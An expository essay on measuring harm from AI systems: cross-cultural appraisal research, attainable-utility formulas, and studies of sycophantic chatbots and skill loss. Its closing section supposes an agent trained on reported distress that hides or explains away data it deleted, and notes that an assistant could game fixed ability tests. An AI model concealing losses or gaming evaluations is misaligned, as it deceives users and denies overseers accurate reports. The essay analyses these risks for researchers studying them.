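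In a 2001 review, Batja Mesquita and Phoebe Ellsworth concluded that people in different cultures link judgments with emotions in broadly similar ways, but that some judgments come more readily in one culture than in another. For example, Ellsworth and Scherer note that Americans often feel strongly that they caused a good outcome, so pride is common among them. Where people are less sure who deserves the credit, they feel unmixed pride less often.

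People in some cultures may also make judgments that Western theorists left out. In 1991, Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama proposed that people in Japan pay attention to how far a situation connects them with others. In *Emotions in Collectivist and Individualist Contexts* (2001), Mesquita compared 86 Dutch people with 171 people of Surinamese or Turkish background living in the Netherlands. She asked about six types of event that the groups had rated as similar in meaning. The Surinamese and Turkish participants' emotions depended more on what an event implied about their social worth and how that worth compared with other people's.

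Turner could treat social worth as one more goal, but a questionnaire about "your plans" might miss it. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, doubts that psychologists will ever have a complete list of judgments, because cultures, families and even individuals may have their own. So a designer who wants to predict felt impact can't assume that a translated American questionnaire covers everything.

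### Problems with recalled emotions

Most of this research begins with an emotion word, which makes the results partly circular. If "anger" means a reaction to unfair treatment, people who try to remember being angry will recall unfair treatment. Scherer acknowledged that his students' answers might partly reflect shared ideas about what usually causes each emotion.

Translation adds to the difficulty. Scherer's team checked many of the questionnaires by having people translate them back into English, but could not verify every language. In English, "disgust" can mean a reaction to rotten food or to a corrupt politician, and a word in another language may cover only one. This could be one reason disgust had the lowest correlation between regions.

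The students were also more alike than the populations of their countries. All of them attended universities, mostly in major cities, and Scherer warned that their familiarity with Western culture might have hidden some cultural differences. In the same project's data on feelings and bodily reactions, the great majority of the variation was between individuals in the same country.

More recently, researchers have avoided some of these problems by showing everyone the same material. In 2024, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared English and Japanese speakers' reactions to the same short videos. For many emotions, including fear and sadness, the two groups' ratings correlated above .9, so they largely agreed on which videos were frightening or sad. The correlation was .74 for pleasantness and about zero (−.07) for arousal, which is how stirred up a person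 feels.

The groups did not agree at all on arousal, which is probably the closest of these ratings to how big a deal something seems. That is a problem for a universal scale of felt impact, although the two languages' words for arousal may not mean quite the same thing. The experiment also does not show how people would react to events in their own lives, because watching a video has little effect on anyone's prospects.

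How long an emotion lasts is another sign of how much an event matters. Verduyn, Van Mechelen and colleagues analyzed emotional episodes from 37 countries and found that unpleasant emotions lasted longer when events conflicted with people's goals. This pattern varied little from country to country. Scherer was a coauthor, and the participants were again recalling past emotions, so the analysis adds less to his own findings than a separate survey would.

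An experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 2021, Ke Wang, Amit Goldenberg and colleagues reported results from 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions. They taught some participants reconstrual or repurposing, the two forms of reappraisal discussed earlier, and both reduced unpleasant emotions. So people in many countries feel better when they think differently about a situation. But participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, and the exercises changed more than what people thought about their own prospects.

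Daniel Sznycer and colleagues moved further from university samples in a 2018 study of 899 people in 15 small-scale communities around the world. Some participants rated how badly they would think of someone who did various things, such as stealing. Others rated how ashamed they would feel if they did those things themselves. The mean correlation between the two sets of ratings was .84. The shame people expected to feel closely matched the standing a person would lose in their community, as Turner's definition predicts if people want their neighbors to think well of them. A simpler possible explanation is that both groups were rating how wrong each act was.

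People in small-scale societies can also see the same offer differently. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 such societies and published the results in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players often refused offers of more than half. The researchers suggested that accepting a large unrequested gift there creates a burdensome debt to the giver. If so, the offer that looks best to an outsider can leave the person who accepts it worse off. Turner's formula gives the right answer here only if the person applying it knows about the custom.

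### Influence and adjustment

In 1984, John Weisz, Fred Rothbaum and Thomas Blackburn argued that American psychologists had concentrated on primary control, which means changing the world to suit oneself, and neglected secondary control, which means adjusting oneself to suit the world. For example, a woman whose new neighbor practices the trumpet every evening can use primary control by asking him to stop, or secondary control by learning to enjoy the music. Weisz and his coauthors thought that Americans put more value on primary control and Japanese people on secondary control, based on evidence from child-rearing, work, religion and psychotherapy.

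The psychologist Hiroshi Azuma replied that secondary control covers too many different things. The woman might put up with the trumpet because she has given up, because she wants to be a good neighbor, or because she plans to ask the man for a favor next month. In the last case, she is still trying to influence him, only more slowly.

Beth Morling, Shinobu Kitayama and Yuri Miyamoto tested the proposed difference in 2002. They asked Americans and Japanese people to describe times when they had influenced their surroundings and times when they had adjusted to them. The Americans gave more recent examples of influence and the Japanese gave more recent examples of adjustment, which suggests that influence was more common in the United States and adjustment was more common in Japan. Other participants then imagined themselves in these situations. The American examples of influence made them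 feel more competent, while the Japanese examples of adjustment made them feel closer to other people. Adjustment therefore brought people something they valued and was not just a way to make the best of failure.

Jaya Sastry and Catherine Ross reported in 1998 that Asians and Asian Americans had a weaker sense of personal control than other people did. A weak sense of control was also less strongly associated with distress among them. The link between control and distress that Yeo and Ong found may therefore be partly cultural.

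None of this is a direct objection to attainable utility, which measures the value of a person's best plan, whether that plan is to influence other people or adjust to them. Suppose quiet evenings after a quarrel with her neighbor would be worth 60 to the woman, while noisy evenings with his friendship would be worth 70. Her attainable utility is then 70, and she gets it by leaving him alone.

Using some substitutes for attainable utility, including empowerment, can lead a designer to count a change as harm even when it benefits the people affected. Suppose an AI system for planning work gives a shared timetable to five colleagues who have always chosen their own hours. Each has fewer ways to affect the day, so their empowerment falls, and a designer who used empowerment would record harm to all five. But if they like working side by side and could never agree on the hours themselves, they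 may all be better off.

Attainable utility works poorly as a measure only when adjustment changes what a person wants. If the woman learns to love the trumpet, the result depends on whether it is measured against her old goals or her new ones, as with adaptive preferences. Cultural differences make it harder to choose between them, since her change of heart may seem an achievement to people who admire the ability to adjust and a surrender to people who admire independence.

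### Differences in valued feelings

People also differ in which feelings they would like to have. *A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation*, by Tsai, Chen and colleagues, combined 124 datasets covering more than 31,000 people, who reported how they usually felt and how they would ideally like to feel. Cultures differed more in ideal feelings than in actual ones. European Americans valued excitement and similar energetic feelings more than East Asian Americans and East Asians did.

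If feelings are among a person's goals, the weight they give each feeling depends partly on culture. Two people could feel equally calm after an event, but one could be closer to how they want to feel. This makes surveys of emotion harder to interpret. A researcher who counted excitement as the main sign of a good result would tend to underrate how well things had gone for people who prefer calm.

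Giving each country its own weight would not solve this. Tsai and colleagues found that European Americans had come to value calm more over time, that East Asian groups differed from one another, and that ideal feelings also varied with age, gender and social status.

### Common goals and local weights

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that people in different cultures judge events by how those events affect their goals, and that which goals they have and how much each one matters depend on where and with whom they live. The evidence is weaker on whether felt impact grows with perceived loss at a similar rate everywhere, which is the question that matters most to Turner. Roseman's study offers some support for a similar rate, but it was small, and the videos suggested that the rate differs.

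If this picture is right, an impact measure could use the same formula everywhere but not the same weights. For a person with several goals, the formula can be written as

$$\text{impact} = \sum_k w_k\,(p_k^{\text{after}} - p_k^{\text{before}})$$

Here $w_k$ is how much the person values goal $k$, and $p_k$ is the chance of achieving it under the person's best overall plan. Suppose an AI agent that manages a laboratory's files gives a researcher's data to a faster colleague. Her chance of publishing her own paper falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the laboratory's chance of publishing a joint paper rises from 0.5 to 0.8. No other plan would do better for her.

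| Value of her own paper | Value of the joint paper | Change from her own paper | Change from the joint paper | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | −30 | +6 | −24 |
| 60 | 150 | −30 | +45 | +15 |

The same decision harms a researcher who mainly wants her own paper and benefits one who mainly wants the laboratory to succeed. Giving a goal the wrong weight can therefore make a harm look like a benefit, or look larger or smaller than it is. Designers who guess the weights from their own lives are likely to get them wrong for people elsewhere, and a national average would still be wrong for many people in that country. The weights have to come from the people affected, through questions that leave room for goals the designer did not think of.

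Shared goals also make it harder for a designer to add up the impact on several people. If all five members of the laboratory value the joint paper at 150, the improvement in its chances counts as 45 five times, or 225 in total, while the researcher's loss of her own paper counts once. That may be fair, since five people want the joint paper, but some of them may want it mainly for the others' sake, and then the total counts the same satisfaction more than once. This error grows as people care more about one another's success, so it would tend to be worst in close-knit groups. It could also make almost any sacrifice by one member look worthwhile.

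## Measuring harm to people affected by AI systems

After people have said which goals matter to them, researchers still need to find out whether an AI system has made those goals harder to achieve. They can ask people how an event affected them, or test what people are able to do. The results often agree, but each method can miss effects that the other detects.

| | Harm felt | Harm not felt |
|---|---|---|
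| Ability lost | A man sends his partner a message that a chatbot wrote. She blocks him, and he regrets sending it. | Programmers work more slowly with an AI tool but believe that it speeds them up. |
| Ability not lost | Baude reads that Claude has deleted his notes, then recovers them all from Dropbox. | An agent removes thousands of duplicate files that nobody needs. |

A measure based only on feelings would count Baude's scare as a harm but miss the programmers' lost time, while one based only on ability would do the opposite. Both would correctly exclude the duplicate files but would also miss the harm when an administrator secretly reads a researcher's messages.

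People can move from one cell to another. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who discovered that their confidence in their work was based on the chatbot's flattery. They lost motivation and began to doubt the work. They felt the harm only when they learned this, which was also when they became better able to judge their work. If surveyed a month earlier, they might have said they were satisfied.

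### Programmers and doctors

The best-known comparison of impressions with performance is a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers estimated afterward that AI had shortened the tasks by 20%.

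Being free to ignore the AI tools does not mean that the programmers lost no ability, because they could have saved the time only if they had known they were losing it. Similarly, the researcher's backup was no use to her until she learned that it existed.

The tools have since improved. METR (2026) ran a second experiment, beginning in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI probably does speed programmers up now, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much. The first trial is therefore a poor guide to today's tools, but it is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them.

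The second experiment was difficult because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Studies of what people can do without an AI system will face the same difficulty, because the people who depend on it most are the least likely to volunteer. It is therefore better to test people's unaided ability before they rely on the system.

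Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence among doctors in a 2025 study. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

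The study was not randomized, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also did not measure whether the doctors felt less skilled. But the patients could not feel a growth that their doctor had missed.

Losing a skill does not always leave people worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Whether the doctors' patients are worse off depends on how often the tool is available. If the tool raised detection to 30% (an invented figure), doctors would have to use it in more than about 79% of colonoscopies for the average detection rate to be higher than before.

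### Chatbot users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that flatter people or agree with them too readily. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm what the person had done and another not to.

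People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The published version, by Cheng and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

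These people could still apologize, so under the best-plan formula they had lost nothing. But they had become less likely to apologize. Under Turner's other version, which is based on what people will probably do, that is a loss if they wanted to make up. The experiment measured intentions, however, not what happened to the relationships. It also compared two chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the second chatbot persuading people to apologize. Only a group with no chatbot could show whether it did.

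Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to look for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted.

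The researchers also looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs up than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values had a lower share. This is probably because people in the second group had noticed that something was wrong, whereas most people in the first group still believed what Claude had told them.

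These figures are rough. Users choose which conversations to rate, and someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the correct rating for three of them. Sharma and colleagues say their definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities," so they would count a user who sends a letter that misstates the user's own views, even if that user could easily have written a better one.

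### A procedure with an invented example

Suppose a legal-aid office gives its trainee lawyers an AI assistant that drafts letters for tenants facing eviction. The office could use five steps to find out whether the assistant harms anyone. The numbers in this example are invented.

**The first step is to list the people affected and their goals.** The trainees use the assistant, but it also affects their supervisors and the tenants. The office asks each group what they want and how much it matters to them. Trainees want to be able to write a sound letter on their own, supervisors want to finish cases on time, and tenants want to keep their homes.

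**Step 2 is choosing a baseline.** The office holds a lottery. Half the trainees get the assistant now and the other half get it in six months, so the second group shows what would have happened without it. At the start, 55% of the letters that trainees write on their own are acceptable. After six months, the figure is 60% for trainees with the assistant and 80% for trainees without it. The first group has gained 5 percentage points compared with where it started, but lost 20 compared with how it would have developed without the assistant.

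The third step is to test what people can do. Trainees in both groups write letters without the assistant, and experienced lawyers mark them without knowing who wrote them. The office also records how many cases finish on time and how many tenants keep their homes. With only 40 letters from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference would run from about 0 to 40 points, even if every letter came from a different trainee.

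In step 4, the office asks the tenants appraisal questions. Yeo and Ong listed 24 questions, each with a nine-point scale, that researchers can use for almost any event. They divided the list into four sets of six because one person might struggle to answer them all. The office chooses seven and shortens the wording. The original questions about the two kinds of coping are very similar, so the office asks separately about practical problems and feelings. The table gives the tenants' average answers.

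| Judgment | Question | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | How much did this matter for your goals? | 9 | 9 |
| Goal congruence | How well did it fit what you wanted? | 5 | 4 |
| Control | How much control did you have? | 5 | 3 |
| Problem-focused coping | Could you deal with the practical problems? | 5 | 3 |
| Emotion-focused coping | Could you deal with your feelings? | 5 | 4 |
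| Fairness | How fair was it? | 6 | 6 |
| Future predictability | Could you tell what would happen next? | 6 | 3 |

None of the 24 questions covers how much the event mattered, so the office adds one: "How badly has this gone for you, from 0 to 10?" It also asks the trainees how many of their next ten letters would be acceptable if they wrote them alone. Everyone answers before seeing any test results.

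**Step 5: Investigate disagreements.** The office puts the results side by side.

| People | Goal | Value | Chance without the assistant | Chance with it | Impact | Change in felt harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Write sound letters alone | 50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −10 | 0 |
| Supervisors | Finish cases on time | 40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +8 | −2 |
| Tenants | Keep their homes | 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | +3 |

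The trainees have lost ability without noticing. Those with the assistant expect eight of their next ten letters to be acceptable, but the tests suggest six. They have probably been judging their ability by the letters they send out, which the assistant helps write.

The tenants show the opposite pattern. They are as likely as before to keep their homes, but they feel worse. They find the process no less fair, but they feel less in control and less able to predict what will happen next. The office interviews some of them and learns that trainees used to phone tenants before writing a letter, but the assistant now takes the facts from the file.

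The office had left tenants' understanding of their own cases off its list of goals. Tenants value this goal at 20, and the share who can explain the next step in their case is 0.5 with the assistant and 0.8 without it, for a loss of 6. But anyone can explain a bad feeling by adding a goal afterward, as with fairness, so the office should check the result with new tenants before relying on it. If the new tenants understand their cases well and still feel worse, they may be objecting to how the office treats them, which is worth knowing even if they have lost no ability.

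The office should not add the three impacts together. The supervisors' gain does not help the trainees, and a value of 40 may not mean the same thing for one person as for another.

### Distorted answers

Personality affects how people answer appraisal questions. Sacchi and Dan-Glauser (2025) reviewed 15 studies of personality and appraisal in *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*. In one study, 500 students read slightly ambiguous social scenarios. Those higher in neuroticism, the tendency to experience unpleasant emotions, felt more powerless, even when the scenario was positive.

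A lottery like the legal-aid office's largely solves this problem for group averages, because both groups should contain a similar mix of personalities. The lottery does not help the office decide which of two tenants has suffered more. Correcting each tenant's answers for personality could also hide real differences in their prospects. A tenant who feels powerless may leave the office's letters unopened, which lowers her chance of keeping her home.

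People also fail to notice how an AI system affects them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one much more inclined to agree with them than the other. They were largely unaware of how this affected the answers they got. One participant blamed their worse performance with the agreeable chatbot on their own uninformed questions. Another rated the less agreeable chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted the participant's mistaken theory.

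More direct questions can help. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots specifically for flattery and uncritical agreement easily told the more flattering ones apart, with ratings that differed by 2.32 standard deviations. But recognizing flattery is easier than working out how it has affected one's own work. In an experiment for *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and the researchers recorded whether they found the rule separately from how confident they were.

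People's reliance on the system being evaluated is harder to correct for. Sharma and colleagues found more signs of actual harm among users who treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it. Those users may also be the most reluctant to criticize it, and some may ask it how to answer the questionnaire. Evaluators should at least have people answer without the system's help, and give more weight to tests than to ratings when people depend on it heavily.

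### Estimates by language models

A company with millions of users cannot interview them all, so it might ask a language model to read about an event and predict how the person involved would appraise it. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from people in the United Kingdom and the United States, who also rated 22 statements about the event, such as "This situation is under my control." For 500 of the accounts, five other people read the account and tried to predict the writer's ratings. Six language models attempted the same task.

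The models did about as well as the human readers. On the five-point scale, the typical error was about 1.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.5 for GPT-5.2 and 1.6 for the readers. But if the authors' ratings were spread evenly over the scale, always choosing the midpoint would also give a typical error of about 1.4. The models may still have picked up real differences between events, since this measure heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Still, the error is too large for judging an individual case. Newer, stronger models may do better.

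The models were worst at judging responsibility, control and certainty, and relatively good at judging whether an event mattered to the person. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) also found that models linked emotions to people's goals but had trouble linking them to responsibility. In the legal-aid example, the problem showed up in the tenants' low ratings of control and predictability, and models are most likely to get these kinds of judgment wrong.

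Models also have difficulty predicting where people will disagree. Sun and colleagues tested whether four of the smaller models could predict which of the 22 statements human readers of a story would disagree about. The correlations ranged from −.12 to .28, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Average appraisals are much more stable. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), the average appraisals of each emotion from two random halves of the human participants correlated at .91. A model might therefore learn to predict a typical reaction fairly well and still be wrong about people whose reactions are unusual, including people an AI system has hurt in an unusual way.

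Sun and colleagues found that the models' predictions improved when they were given the writer's own explanation of how they had judged the event. Most of the predictions got worse when the models used explanations they had generated themselves. Asking the people affected a few open questions may therefore be more useful than having the model reason more.

Even a perfect estimate would only predict what people think, and people can be wrong about what they have lost. For the 16 programmers in METR's first trial, it would have predicted that they felt faster, although they were actually slower. Companies could reasonably use a model to choose which cases to follow up, as long as they also follow up some at random. Otherwise, they will miss losses that the person didn't notice and the model didn't detect.

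### Training on reported distress

Suppose a developer trains an agent to keep people's reported distress low, instead of penalizing changes in attainable utility. The agent then deletes the researcher's data by mistake. The table shows three things it could do next, again with invented numbers.

| The agent's response | Reported distress (0 to 10) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her and restores the backup | 3 | 5 |
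| Tells her and persuades her that the data never mattered | 2 | 40 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 40 |

Training an agent on the distress of the person affected would favor saying nothing about deleted data, at least until that person noticed it was gone. The agent would not need to intend to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before good ratings. Claude's message listing the files it had deleted presumably upset Baude, but it also told him what to recover. Training on his distress at that moment would have discouraged both the message and the deletion.

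There is some evidence that users favor flattering chatbots in their ratings. Cheng's participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to repair their relationships. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version.

But instead of training directly on raw ratings, many developers use a preference model, which learns from people's choices to score possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers from Claude that could disempower the user. Choosing the answer that the preference model scored highest, from as many as 32, did not much change how common such answers were.

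Distress still matters, and a developer may reasonably want an agent to comfort people. Comforting someone can also help them act, but the developer cannot assume it will. In *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context*, Behnke, Lakens and colleagues (2024) taught half of 300 video-game players to see both a stressful match and their body's reaction to it as helpful. These players did no better than the others in a cash-prize tournament. The players were not very stressed to begin with, so the training might work better for people who are.

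A safer approach is to reward the agent for what people can do afterward, such as whether the researcher can finish her analysis, and to treat reports of distress as a reason to investigate. The agent should have no access to the questionnaires and no say in who receives them. Some of the tests should come months later, when reassurance has worn off and people are more likely to have noticed hidden losses. Tests of ability can also mislead if the agent learns their contents. If the legal-aid office always tested trainees on the same three letters, an assistant trained on the results might drill them on those letters and teach them little else, so the office would have to keep changing the test.
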